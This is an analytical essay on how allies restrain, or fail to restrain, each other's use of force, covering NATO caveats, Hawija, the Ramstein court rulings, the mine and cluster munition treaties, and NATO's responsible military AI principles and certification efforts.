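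Countries with looser rules filled in for restricted contingents, took more of the casualties and resented it. Some officers called the restricted contingents "rations-consumers". General John Craddock, then NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that caveats "increase the risk to every service member deployed in Afghanistan". Saideman and Auerswald argue that caveats and troop shortages together eased the pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009. They probably blame caveats too much, since a new American president was also changing the strategy, but troops were certainly scarce enough for the restrictions to matter.

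The same study contains some of the best evidence for the opposite claim, that wanting to operate together loosens constraints. NATO members spent much of several summits trying to reduce caveats. Flexible contingents also seemed to gain influence. In the Balkans, a country's influence over NATO's decisions had depended mostly on how many troops it sent. In Afghanistan, it also depended on what those troops could do, so Canada appeared to have more influence than Germany despite sending fewer troops. According to the interviews, Sarkozy understood this. He wanted France to have a larger role in NATO and moved a battalion from Kabul to the more dangerous province of Kapisa, which let some American units go south.

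These partners relaxed their rules as much for status as from fear of abandonment. Germany also relaxed its rules a little when fighting spread to the north in 2009. Its defence minister lifted some of the limits on offensive operations and heavy weapons, apparently without telling parliament's defence committee, whose members were surprised to learn of it that July. Saideman and Auerswald think a controversial air strike in September probably reversed the change in practice.

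### Iraq and Libya: turning back, or staying at home

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of a single jet could refuse a strike. Australian aircrew flew under Australian rules of engagement inside an American-led air campaign, and they declined some strikes when they could not satisfy those rules. Australia had accepted treaty limits on targeting that the United States had not. The Americans did not rewrite the campaign to suit the Australians. The refusals show that Australia kept its own standard, but they are little evidence of whether any building was spared, because it is hard to establish whether another country's jet later hit the same targets.

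A government can support a war and still object to how its allies fight it. The Australians had joined an ad hoc coalition of governments that wanted to take part, yet Saideman and Auerswald point out that caveats restricted several of its members.

NATO members took on different tasks in the 2011 Libya campaign. Eight bombed ground targets: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. The Netherlands, Spain and Turkey helped enforce the no-fly zone or the arms embargo but did not bomb. Germany, which had abstained when the UN Security Council authorised the operation, stayed out and withdrew its crews from NATO's radar aircraft over the Mediterranean. It then sent crews for the same type of aircraft to Afghanistan, relieving its allies there.

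The United States played an unusual role in this campaign by leading the opening strikes and then moving mostly into support. It left the larger share of the bombing to the Europeans and Canadians, who depended on its tankers and surveillance. The willing members covered for those that abstained, so Germany's absence did not make the bombing any less severe, but the extra work wore out crews and ran down stocks of bombs.

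Saideman (2009) argued in a policy brief that caveats reflected profound differences over the use of force, and that NATO was therefore unlikely to agree on further operations outside its own area in the near to medium future. He was right about the differences, and Auerswald and Saideman later used the Libyan campaign to argue that their findings about members' domestic politics during the war in Afghanistan applied elsewhere. But the differences didn't stop NATO from intervening in Libya less than two years after the brief, perhaps because members that disliked the bombing could allow it without taking part in it. The freedom to opt out may make it easier for a lead nation to get political backing for methods that some of its partners would not use.

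### Hawija: a red card without the facts

In June 2015 Dutch F-16s struck an Islamic State bomb-making workshop in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives stored there destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. At least 70 civilians died, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. NL Times cites research by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and others that puts the figure at 85 or more.

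The Netherlands, as part of a US-led coalition, could have refused the target but didn't. An independent committee under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, spent years investigating what went wrong. The Ministry of Defence received its report on 27 January 2025, almost ten years after the strike (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025).

The Dutch approved the bombing of Hawija after an American assessment that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The committee found that the American intelligence was incomplete and inaccurate. The Dutch had too little access to the intelligence behind the decision and, according to PAX's summary, had to rely entirely on their ally. Even afterwards, they appear not to have had the full, uncensored American investigation into the deaths.

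The committee also found that the Dutch military went ahead with the strike even though it knew that the site held a large quantity of explosives and that the risk to civilians could be serious. The Dutch lacked reliable information on how much was stored there. The ministry still maintains that the strike was lawful.

The allies did not disagree over Hawija, so none of the four ways a disagreement can end applies. The Netherlands had its own lawyers and aircraft and a veto, but no independent way to check the American estimate. A sound American assessment and a bad one would have looked much the same to Dutch officials, so the United States had little reason to fear a Dutch veto.

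The Netherlands later tightened its own practices. The Dutch government agreed to a €4 million compensation scheme for the area after a parliamentary vote, though it denied liability. In March 2025 it accepted all of the committee's recommendations. Just Security describes a separate committee of defence ministry staff, which advised planners to consider the risk of depending on partners in the intelligence chain and the time between the last intelligence update and the strike. Both suggestions are sensible, but they govern what the Netherlands does with American information and do not oblige the United States to share more of it.

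### Where restraint spread, and where it only moved

Of these campaigns, only Kosovo offers clear evidence that partners restrained the whole operation. France delayed attacks, got NATO to use a milder weapon in the first strike on the power grid, and kept one bridge standing. It could do this because the three leaders had agreed to decide together on certain targets, no matter whose aircraft would attack them. France was also hard to ignore because it had the second-largest air force in the campaign, with 60 aircraft at the start and 100 by the end, and because NATO badly wanted to look united.

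Elsewhere, when some allies refused a task, others mostly did it instead. Other contingents in Afghanistan did what the Canadians or Germans could not, and eight air forces bombed Libya while other members patrolled or stayed at home. The refusals still kept each government's forces within limits it could justify, and the lead nation lost time and flexibility. But they did not protect civilians near a target if another ally bombed it.

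Allies may also have restrained some operations indirectly. A commander who has to find a substitute may decide that the mission isn't worth the trouble, particularly when the substitutes are already busy. This restraint is hard to see because official histories miss operations that never happened.

Commanders thought allied restrictions seriously hampered their operations. NATO officials said that up to half of the strikes planned for the first week of the Kosovo campaign did not go ahead because of the weather and "other considerations", which often meant an ally's refusal. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who commanded the air campaign, could not mass his aircraft for an integrated plan and had to attack targets piecemeal as approvals came through. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* reports that he told the Senate Armed Services Committee he would have "gone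 for the head of the snake" if given a free hand. One official complained that a US surveillance aircraft could spot vehicles moving on the ground but could not direct jets onto them, because permission took too long.

There are reasons to discount these complaints somewhat. Short's approach might have ended the war sooner, or it might have split the alliance in the first week. Many of the delays also had causes other than allied restrictions. Lambeth, who is very critical of the allies, also describes planners who expected a war of a few days and had no smooth process for developing targets until late April. Clark and Short, both Americans, argued throughout the war about whether to bomb Serbian troops in Kosovo or the government's infrastructure around Belgrade. William Cohen, the US defense secretary, and Shelton told the Senate that the campaign could not have happened without allied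 bases, transit rights and political support. If so, the restricted campaign should be compared with no campaign, or a much more difficult one.

### Software has no pilot to turn back

Some of these restrictions would be easy to write into a targeting program. The Kosovo vetoes depended on where a target was, where the bomber took off and how many civilians might suffer. A program can check the first two against a map and a flight plan, and the third against an estimate, if the estimate is reliable. Germany's ban on leaving the north would also be simple. Its rule about imminent attacks would be much harder, because someone has to judge what a group of armed men is about to do.

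An aircrew's last-minute doubt is even harder to replace. Australian aircrews in 2003 could look at a target and decide that it didn't meet their rules. An autonomous weapon can have a threshold below which it will not attack, but somebody sets that threshold beforehand, and it may well be an engineer in the lead nation. A Canadian or German officer might also avoid a risky operation because he could imagine the debate at home. A program won't apply this kind of soft caveat unless its designers foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it.

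Pilots were not always the safeguard that governments claimed. After the Hawija attack, the Dutch defence minister told parliament that the pilot could have aborted it if he had been concerned about the risks. The committee found this was wrong. According to DutchNews, the weapons were released remotely and the pilot had no say in it. Members of parliament had relied on a human check that did not exist, in an operation by their own air force. They would find it even harder to learn whether an ally's operator can stop an ally's drone.

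Software is also likely to make substitution quicker. Hillier had to find another battalion, persuade its commander and move it. In the command network that Posey and Stenzel describe, if the Dutch declined a target, the matching program could offer it to the next suitable aircraft within seconds. The refusal would barely hinder the lead nation unless the other aircraft were out of range or out of bombs. A partner's red card for its own forces would then give it less leverage than it had in Afghanistan, though the partner could still keep those forces out of strikes it objected to.

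Control over territory should remain more useful as a restriction, because a program can't replace a runway. So should a say in targeting like the one France had in 1999, but it would have to take a different form. French officials spent days arguing over the party headquarters, with a photograph and a casualty estimate in front of them. No government could do that for thousands of targets a day. It would have to negotiate categories and thresholds before the campaign, as Clinton proposed to Chirac, and then find a way to check that the program was applying them.

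## What does the law require when an ally uses a weapon its partner rejects?

In most of these disputes the partner was free to agree, so the lead nation could keep pressing until it did. A legal duty to refuse would help a weaker partner resist that pressure, because its ministers could say they had no choice. The lead nation would also know in advance which methods would lead the partner to withhold help.

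Two allies can both obey the law while one of them uses a weapon the other has given up, because NATO does not hold its members to a single legal code. Hill (2020), in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, cites a description of the alliance's approach as pragmatic, in that it expects each state in an operation to act lawfully under the rules that apply to that state. Hill, who had just left his post as NATO's legal adviser, also warned that allies use the same terms in their AI strategies without clearly agreeing on what those terms mean for a particular system.

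A hypothetical case shows how much help the second ally may give. A small coastal state runs a listening station that locates radars by their signals. It sends the positions in real time to an ally's autonomous munitions, which circle offshore and attack any radar that their software classes as part of the enemy's air defences. One munition destroys a civilian airport's radar and kills four technicians.

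### Helping another state break the law

The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state that aids or assists another in an internationally wrongful act is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would have been wrongful had the assisting state committed it. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law.

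The ally must first have done something wrongful, and a fatal mistake does not always break the law. The attack may have been lawful if the ally had tested its software properly and had good reason to trust it near an airport. If the ally knew the software confused airport radars with military ones and launched the munitions anyway, it probably broke its duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

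The coastal state's contribution is easier to establish. Under the Commission's commentary, the help must have contributed significantly to the act but need not have been essential to it. A live feed of target positions would almost certainly qualify.

Lawyers disagree most about what the assisting state must have had in mind. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the state must have given its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. On a strict reading, the coastal state is not responsible even if it knew about the fault, because it wanted the munitions to hit only air defences. Other lawyers reply that a state which is practically certain how an ally will use its help is responsible even if it regrets the result.

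Lawyers also disagree about when ignorance excuses a state. Suppose the coastal state had read news reports of two earlier strikes on airports and decided not to ask about them. Many would treat this deliberate blindness as knowledge. Fewer would hold the state responsible if it had merely been careless, and hardly any would if the ally had given it a convincing assurance.

Article 16 complicates the argument that partners will insist on checking human control. A partner that investigates an ally's software may acquire the knowledge that makes it responsible, so it is legally safer accepting a liaison officer's word. The Dutch did roughly that before the bombing of Hawija, but they dropped the bombs themselves and were therefore responsible for doing so.

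Another limit of Article 16 is that it does not require a state to keep away from a weapon that is lawful for the ally using it. Suppose the coastal state had joined a treaty banning autonomous weapons and its ally had not. The ally would break no obligation merely by using one, so the coastal state would not be assisting a wrongful act. Article 16 would apply only if the strike itself were unlawful.

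### The duty to ensure respect

Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 requires more, at least on some readings. The parties undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions in all circumstances. In its 2016 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets those words as imposing two duties regarding other states. The first is not to encourage or assist violations, and the committee thinks a state that knowingly assists them breaches this duty, whatever it intended. The second is to do what it reasonably can to prevent and end violations, a duty that grows with the state's influence over the offender.

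On this reading, the coastal state should ask how the software distinguishes radars before opening the feed, even if no one has told it of a problem. It should perhaps also withhold positions near the airport. If it has good reason to expect more strikes like the first, it should stop the feed until the ally has dealt with the fault. This is probably the closest general law comes to requiring partners to check each other's systems.

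But the United States rejects the second duty, and other governments doubt how far it goes, so a partner may cite it to a lead nation that does not recognise it. Even the duty's supporters can't say exactly how many questions a small state must ask a much stronger ally, or what counts as a satisfactory answer.

### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the Protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

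The duty to review a weapon falls on the state acquiring it. The coastal state does not have to review its ally's munitions, and the ally does not have to show anyone its own review. But if the coastal state adapts the listening station to guide weapons with no person in between, its lawyers could reasonably treat the station and the data link together as a new means of warfare. They could not review it without knowing how the munitions use the data.

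Article 36 could therefore give a partner a respectable reason to ask detailed questions before a campaign, when it can still refuse without much consequence. But the answers might soon be out of date, because the ally could update the software in the second week of fighting, after the partner's lawyers had reviewed it.

### Ramstein: how much help is too much?

Germany has had to consider the legality of lending its territory to an ally since at least 1958, when American aircraft used German airfields during an intervention in Lebanon. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the West German government denied that the intervention was unlawful, but seems to have accepted that lending territory for an unlawful attack would itself be wrongful. In 2025 the German Constitutional Court considered a satellite relay at the American air base at Ramstein, a less visible kind of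 help.

American crews fly armed drones over the Middle East from the United States. One satellite cannot carry the signals the whole way because of the Earth's curvature, so they pass through Ramstein. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a digest of the judgment for German law students, gives the sequence of events. The US forces told the German defence ministry about the planned relay station in April 2010 and November 2011. In December 2011 the ministry replied that it had no objection. On 29 August 2012 a drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaida.

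Relatives of the dead sued Germany in 2014 to make it stop the United States from using Ramstein for such strikes, without asking for compensation. They argued that the right to life in Germany's constitution obliged the government to protect them too.

An administrative court in Cologne dismissed the claim in 2015. In 2019, a higher court in Münster partly reversed this and ordered the government to make sure that the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law (GPIL, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig restored the dismissal in 2020. According to Rešlová, in *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, the court thought the government was already meeting any duty it had and did not have to do more.

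The German government had been reluctant to discuss the relay at Ramstein. After the Münster ruling, Andrej Hunko, a member of the German parliament, complained in a press release, *German government must stop the drone war in Ramstein*, that officials had answered questions for years by saying that no drones took off or landed there. That answer gave members of parliament no information about the signals relayed through the base.

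The relatives finally lost on 15 July 2025. The judges had to decide whether the German constitution obliged the government to protect the relatives, but Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) described the outcome as a ruling that Berlin was not violating international law.

They began with a broad principle. Germany has a general mandate to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even when the danger arises abroad, comes from another state and threatens people who are not German. But an individual can't enforce that mandate. As Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain, it becomes an enforceable duty only when two conditions hold:

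1. The danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
2. There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life.

The second condition requires weighty evidence. Isolated violations are not enough, and past violations may suggest that more will follow but do not prove it. A claimant can also rely on decisions of international courts and reports from human rights organisations. But German courts must give decisive weight to their own government's view of the law if that view is defensible.

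The relatives had a strong case on the first condition. The relay station had been built specially for these operations, and the government had known about it. The judges wrote that this appeared to give Germany a special responsibility, even though German officials had no part in choosing targets.

The complaint failed on the second condition. The United States considers formal or functional members of an armed group to be legitimate targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower view, which in principle requires direct participation in hostilities. The judges found both the American position and the German government's acceptance of it defensible. A claimant therefore has to show more than that the ally is probably wrong about the law.

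Ermert reports in *Ramstein landmark ruling* that the judges did not accept a high number of deaths alone as sufficient evidence of systematic violations. She cites a New America Foundation estimate that the drone war in Yemen killed up to 1,800 people, up to 150 of them civilians. The court referred to a "fundamental trust between allies" that survives legal disagreements, provided the ally's position stays within what international law permits. It also treated Germany's ability to form alliances as a constitutional interest that judges should weigh when deciding how far to protect people abroad.

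Because the second condition was not met, the court did not say what Germany would otherwise have had to do, including whether an American assurance and some diplomatic talks would have been enough.

*No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), by ECCHR, which supported the relatives, said the court had failed to send a strong signal. Andreas Schüller, who works at ECCHR, also saw some good in the ruling, telling Ermert that it left open the possibility of future cases. Both reactions seem fair, because after the Ramstein ruling a German government can't treat a data relay as solely its ally's concern, but it will very rarely have to close one.

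If the coastal state were Germany, its feed would probably satisfy the first condition, since Germany would have set up the link to serve the munitions. One destroyed airport radar would not satisfy the second. But software makes the same error under the same conditions. If the program mistakes airport radars for military ones, every munition carrying it has the fault, so the violations could be more systematic than those of a hundred pilots making separate mistakes. To prove this, a claimant would need the ally's test results.

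In February 2026 Germany's Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint about licences to export German gearboxes for Israeli tanks. A lower court had applied the Ramstein test and called the licences "normatively neutral", because the government had no influence over how Israel later used the equipment. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance* (2026) argues that the complainant could not have offered better proof without confidential information from the Israeli military. A live targeting feed looks less neutral than a gearbox, but victims of a bad strike would have the same difficulty getting evidence. Frau and Brunner also note, with some surprise, that the court again invoked Germany's ability to form alliances, although Israel is not a treaty ally. Judges may therefore show similar deference to partners in a temporary coalition.

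### Landmines and a ban on any assistance

Under general international law, a state rarely has to refuse help because it has renounced a weapon that its ally still uses, but a treaty can create that duty. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. By 2013 every NATO member had joined except the United States, the alliance's strongest member, and that remained the case for more than a decade.

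The treaty's members promise never, under any circumstances, "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it forbids them to do. "Anyone" includes an ally that has not joined. This closes the gap in Article 16, because the promise applies whether or not the ally is breaking any law.

The treaty has no special clause on joint operations, so its members had to work out what the ban meant for soldiers fighting beside Americans. According to Human Rights Watch (2010), many of them agreed that in such operations they may not:

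- take part in planning the use of mines;
- agree to rules of engagement that allow mines;
- accept orders to lay them, ask others to, or train others to;
- knowingly gain a military benefit from another force's mines;
- guard, store or transport them.

This list is demanding. Suppose the coastal state's sensors track infantry moving inland, and its ally wants their positions so it can scatter mines across their route. Sharing the positions would look very much like taking part in the planning. Even sheltering behind the finished minefield might count as knowingly benefiting from it.

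Some allies preferred a looser standard. Australia, Britain and Canada attached similarly worded statements to their ratifications, saying that merely taking part in operations with a force that uses mines is not assistance. They disagreed with the stricter members about how involved a soldier could be in using mines before participation became assistance.

### Cluster munitions and Article 21

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small bomblets. Some don't explode when they land, and these kill civilians later. When governments negotiated a ban on these weapons in 2007 and 2008, they copied the Ottawa Convention's rule on assistance. The Monitor (2011), a factsheet from the network that tracks both treaties, reports that some states worried about how this rule would affect joint operations with countries outside the treaty.

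Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan were among the governments that pressed for an exception. The United States stayed out of the talks but lobbied its allies. Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, warned in May 2008 that the draft treaty could prevent American ships from helping with disaster relief, because most US military units stocked cluster munitions. At the final conference in Dublin that month, the conference president asked a Swiss diplomat, Ambassador Schraner, to look for a compromise. Delegates discussed her paper, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' record of the session.

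The result was Article 21. According to ICRC's *Interoperability and National Legislation* (2012), a limited number of states saw the article as critical to their supporting, signing and ratifying the treaty. Without it, the ban would probably have been stricter and had fewer American allies as members.

Paragraph 1 tells members to encourage other states to join.

Paragraph 2 also requires a member to notify non-member governments of its obligations, promote the treaty's norms and make its "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. A member that fights beside the United States must therefore still object to the weapon, though the paragraph doesn't specify how strongly.

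Despite Article 1, which includes the ban on assistance, paragraph 3 allows members and their personnel to engage in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids to members. A British officer can therefore serve in an American-led headquarters or fly in the same air campaign, even though American aircraft might drop cluster bombs.

Paragraph 4 lists what the exception does not permit. A member still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, or itself stockpile, transfer or use them. It also may not "expressly request" their use where the choice of munition is within its exclusive control.

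The last of these limits applies only when an officer asks for cluster munitions by name and has exclusive control over the choice of weapon. Suppose a ground officer from a member state calls for an air strike on a trench. If the officer asks only for help and the American pilot decides to drop a cluster bomb, paragraph 4 does not apply. If the officer asks for a cluster bomb by name, but the pilot or the American headquarters has the final say, paragraph 4 still does not forbid the request, because the choice is not within the officer's exclusive control. In a US-led campaign, such an officer would rarely have exclusive control over an American jet's weapons.

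The main dispute about Article 21 is whether anything else forbids the request. Critics argue that paragraph 3 allows a member to take part in joint operations but leaves the ban on assistance in force during them. On this reading, the paragraph would protect a soldier who serves in the same campaign as a cluster strike, but not one who helps carry it out. Human Rights Watch (2010) acknowledges that governments disagreed about this during the negotiations. The text gives some support to each side. Paragraph 3 begins by setting Article 1 aside, but it then permits only cooperation, and members must still try to discourage the weapon's use.

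The ICRC's position is close to the critics' on the most direct kinds of help. It thinks the treaty still prohibits transporting cluster munitions, training others to use them and specifically requesting their use, and it does not add the qualification about exclusive control. It distinguishes ordering the use of cluster munitions from passing on such an order in a chain of command.

National laws differ on how much help they allow. In New Zealand, a member of the armed forces commits no offence "merely by engaging" in operations with a non-member's forces, so more direct help is still a crime. The wording of Ireland's exemption looks broader, but its government says it covers only unintended, remote or indirect help. Canada's 2014 law lets its officers direct or authorise activities in which an ally may use cluster munitions. Canada's former chief negotiator, Earl Turcotte, had resigned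 in protest at the government's plans for the law.

Members have also used Article 21 to resist criticising their allies. In 2015 a review conference in Dubrovnik condemned any use of cluster munitions "by any actor". Human Rights Watch (2021) records that Australia, Britain, Canada and Lithuania entered reservations because they considered so absolute a condemnation incompatible with Article 21. The British campaign group Article 36 disagrees, and says members fulfil their duty to discourage use by condemning documented cases.

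The argument continued in June 2025, when a member of the British parliament asked whether the government was too confident that Article 21 would protect it from legal challenge. According to Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, the member cited a 2010 study by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, which concluded that the prohibition on assistance applies at all times.

### Foreign stocks and transit

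Both treaties forbid members to stockpile the weapons, but the United States kept some of its stocks in member states. Italy, Spain and Norway had the United States remove its anti-personnel mines. Germany and Japan held that the American mines on their territory were not under their jurisdiction or control, and that the treaty therefore did not require them to act.

Under Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a member may not "itself" stockpile the weapons, but the article does not clearly settle whether an ally may keep stocks on the member's territory. Campaigners and the ICRC think a member must not allow foreign stocks on territory under its jurisdiction or control. The United States removed its cluster munitions from Norway and Britain in 2010. But according to American diplomatic cables leaked that year, British and American officials had discussed case-by-case exceptions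 for temporary storage, and a British official had suggested waiting until parliament had dealt with the treaty before finishing the arrangement.

The law on transit is even less settled. The treaty never mentions transit by name, though the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign network, considers it banned (Human Rights Watch, 2011). After the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, some passed through Germany, which is a member of the treaty. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, said that month that his country still opposed the weapon but could not block the United States in the present situation. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, noted that Britain had signed a treaty that discourages the use of cluster munitions. His statement was roughly what paragraph 2 calls for, but it did not stop the shipments.

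### The withdrawals

Six decisions by five states have since reduced the membership of the two treaties.

| State | Treaty | Notice of withdrawal | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
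| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments gave Russia as the reason. Lithuania argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not give up an effective weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, cited the long-term danger from it.

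Ukraine notified the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the Ottawa Convention. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine's legal position is doubtful.

None of these governments said publicly that an ally had made them leave. Their withdrawals are better evidence that a ban can be undone by fear of an enemy than by the wish to operate with allies. But they did bring five allies closer to American rules, which will simplify joint planning on NATO's eastern border.

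### Did the bans change the Americans or the allies?

For two decades after invading Iraq in 2003, the United States rarely used either weapon. In 2008 it announced that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Campaigners reasonably credit this restraint to the stigma that the treaties created.

It is hard to say how much allies contributed to American restraint. Unexploded bomblets had killed American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, and precision weapons were taking over many of the same tasks, so the Pentagon had its own reasons for using fewer cluster munitions. In 2017 it dropped the 2018 deadline. The United States then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, despite its allies' objections, and anti-personnel mines in 2024. If American restraint had come mainly from a wish to keep partners content, the restraint should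 have lasted longer, since most of those partners were still in the treaties.

The clearest effect was on where American weapons were stored. American mines left Norway, Italy and Spain, and American cluster munitions left Norway and Britain, because the hosts' own treaty obligations made the stocks hard to justify. But most of the weapons were moved elsewhere. The need to cooperate did more to weaken the rules than to restrain the ally. While negotiating the cluster munitions treaty, its future members added an exception for joint operations, and some later read it broadly enough to allow fairly direct help. They kept their own forces away from the weapon but required little of the ally that used it.

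As of October 2026, UN talks have produced no binding agreement on autonomous weapons. An ally that objects to such a weapon therefore has no treaty ban on assistance to cite and must rely on the general rules of international law. If governments do negotiate a treaty, the allies of the United States will very likely ask for a clause like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

Such a clause would leave even more room for cooperation than the original. If a partner nominates a radar site and the coalition's software assigns an autonomous munition to attack it, the partner has not expressly requested that weapon and never had exclusive control over the choice. The partner's obligations would also be harder to enforce at home, because a host country cannot see a software setting change the way Norway could see American mines leave its depots.

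## What have allies promised each other about military AI?

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so allies have relied on political promises. Since 2021, NATO's members have endorsed principles for military AI, the United States has collected endorsements for its own declaration, and governments have met at three summits on the subject. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

A promise could still help a cautious partner. Any government can withhold intelligence or the use of an airfield, but it may lack evidence about its ally's system, or a reason for refusing that the ally has already accepted. The most useful promise for such a partner would allow or require members to withhold data, certification or participation from any system that failed an agreed test. A minister could then cite the failed test instead of accusing an ally of recklessness.

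### Six principles and one targeting program

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In August 2021, Zoe Stanley-Lockman compared US allies' views in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She classed the views as articulated, emerging or nascent, since some defence ministries had worked out a position on AI ethics while others had barely started.

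Allies agreed on general values fairly easily. In October 2021 NATO adopted its first AI strategy, which contains six Principles of Responsible Use. Five closely match the American list, and the sixth is lawfulness. Members committed to applying the principles to any AI they develop or consider deploying.

Suppose a member has a program that searches satellite images for buildings where an enemy may be storing missiles, and ranks them for attack.

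Lawfulness requires the member to develop and use the program in accordance with national and international law. The member's lawyers would have to examine, among other things, how the program treats a building whose use is in doubt. But allies disagree about whether such a building counts as civilian, so the same program could pass an American legal review and fail another ally's.

The principle of responsibility and accountability requires that a person clearly answer for how the member uses the program, but it doesn't require that person to study each building. If an officer approves a list of 200 buildings with one click, the officer is responsible for all 200, and the member has arguably met the principle.

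Explainability and traceability would let an analyst see why the program ranked one warehouse above another, and let an investigator trace a bad strike back to the images behind it. But the program only has to be "appropriately understandable", and the member can carry out the review at national level without involving its allies.

Reliability is probably the most demanding principle, because tests can show that a system has failed it. The program needs an explicit, well-defined use, and the member must test it for that use throughout its life. If the developers tested it on desert depots in summer, the member should not use it on a snow-covered port until someone has tested it there. But NATO set no minimum accuracy, and here too a member can satisfy the principle with a national certification procedure.

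Governability requires that operators be able to notice when the program goes wrong, for example by recommending schools as targets, and switch it off. The principle calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" but does not require a person to approve each target, so an autonomous munition could comply if its operators could disengage it when it went wrong.

Finally, bias mitigation requires active steps to minimise unintended bias in the program and its data. A program trained mainly on one country's buildings might mistake a grain store elsewhere for a military depot. In *Encoded Bias*, a 2026 commentary for the NATO Association of Canada, McDermid gives the example of software that mistakes civilian men for combatants. She also points out a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping a model accurate.

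NATO's strategy gives a partner little basis for refusing. NATO described the principles as a baseline, but it set no consequence for failing to meet them and did not require members to show their test results to anyone else. The principles also leave existing national and international obligations unchanged, so members are as free to refuse as before.

### The certificate that was due in 2023

In its 2022 autonomy plan, NATO described the principles as a common baseline for trustworthiness and interoperability. Allies who build their systems to the same principles should be able to trust and connect them more easily. But the baseline is too broad to settle a host government's biggest worry, whether a drone can strike without an officer's approval. A drone that needs approval for every strike and a drone that needs none could both meet it.

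The plan seems to allow for this. One of its aims is for allies to deploy their autonomous systems together while managing "different levels of autonomy". Members would need to understand how their systems differ, but would not have to make the systems equally strict. NATO also promised to align itself with guiding principles that governments had endorsed at the UN in 2019. Those principles affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and NATO's commitment to them added no new limit.

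NATO defence ministers agreed in October 2022 to create the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which is supposed to turn the principles into something engineers can use. Each NATO country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's mandate is to produce toolkits, help NATO apply the principles and serve as a forum where members compare practices.

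Under the mandate, NATO's staff must comply with the board's certification standard once it exists, and the leaders of its AI projects must periodically assess their own work against the principles. National governments may choose whether to use the board's materials. Most of the aircraft, munitions and targeting software in a coalition belong to those governments, so the compulsory rules do not cover most of the systems a partner might worry about.

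The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI. This is reasonable if it prevents a year of paperwork for a program that sorts maintenance records, but it also gives anyone impatient with a test an argument for skipping the test.

NATO began work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023 and expected to finish it by the end of that year. The standard was meant to turn the principles into concrete checks, especially for governability, traceability and reliability. NATO planned a process standard, which generally sets out the steps a team must follow in building and testing a system. Such a certificate can give a partner some confidence that the developers worked carefully, but it doesn't show how often the system makes errors such as mistaking a school for a barracks.

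NATO does not appear to have published the standard. Its revised 2024 AI strategy kept all six principles, but NATO still planned to find out which testing laboratories and certification bodies were available and to develop recommendations on best practice. In 2026, McDermid still described the certification framework as a work in progress. She says a paper that year from NATO's science organisation proposed a method for assessing systems against the principles but left gaps in measurement.

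An unpublished standard may exist, because NATO has kept at least one related document private. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, said in 2024 that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who build or buy AI. The NATO version follows the alliance's principles but is not public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*.

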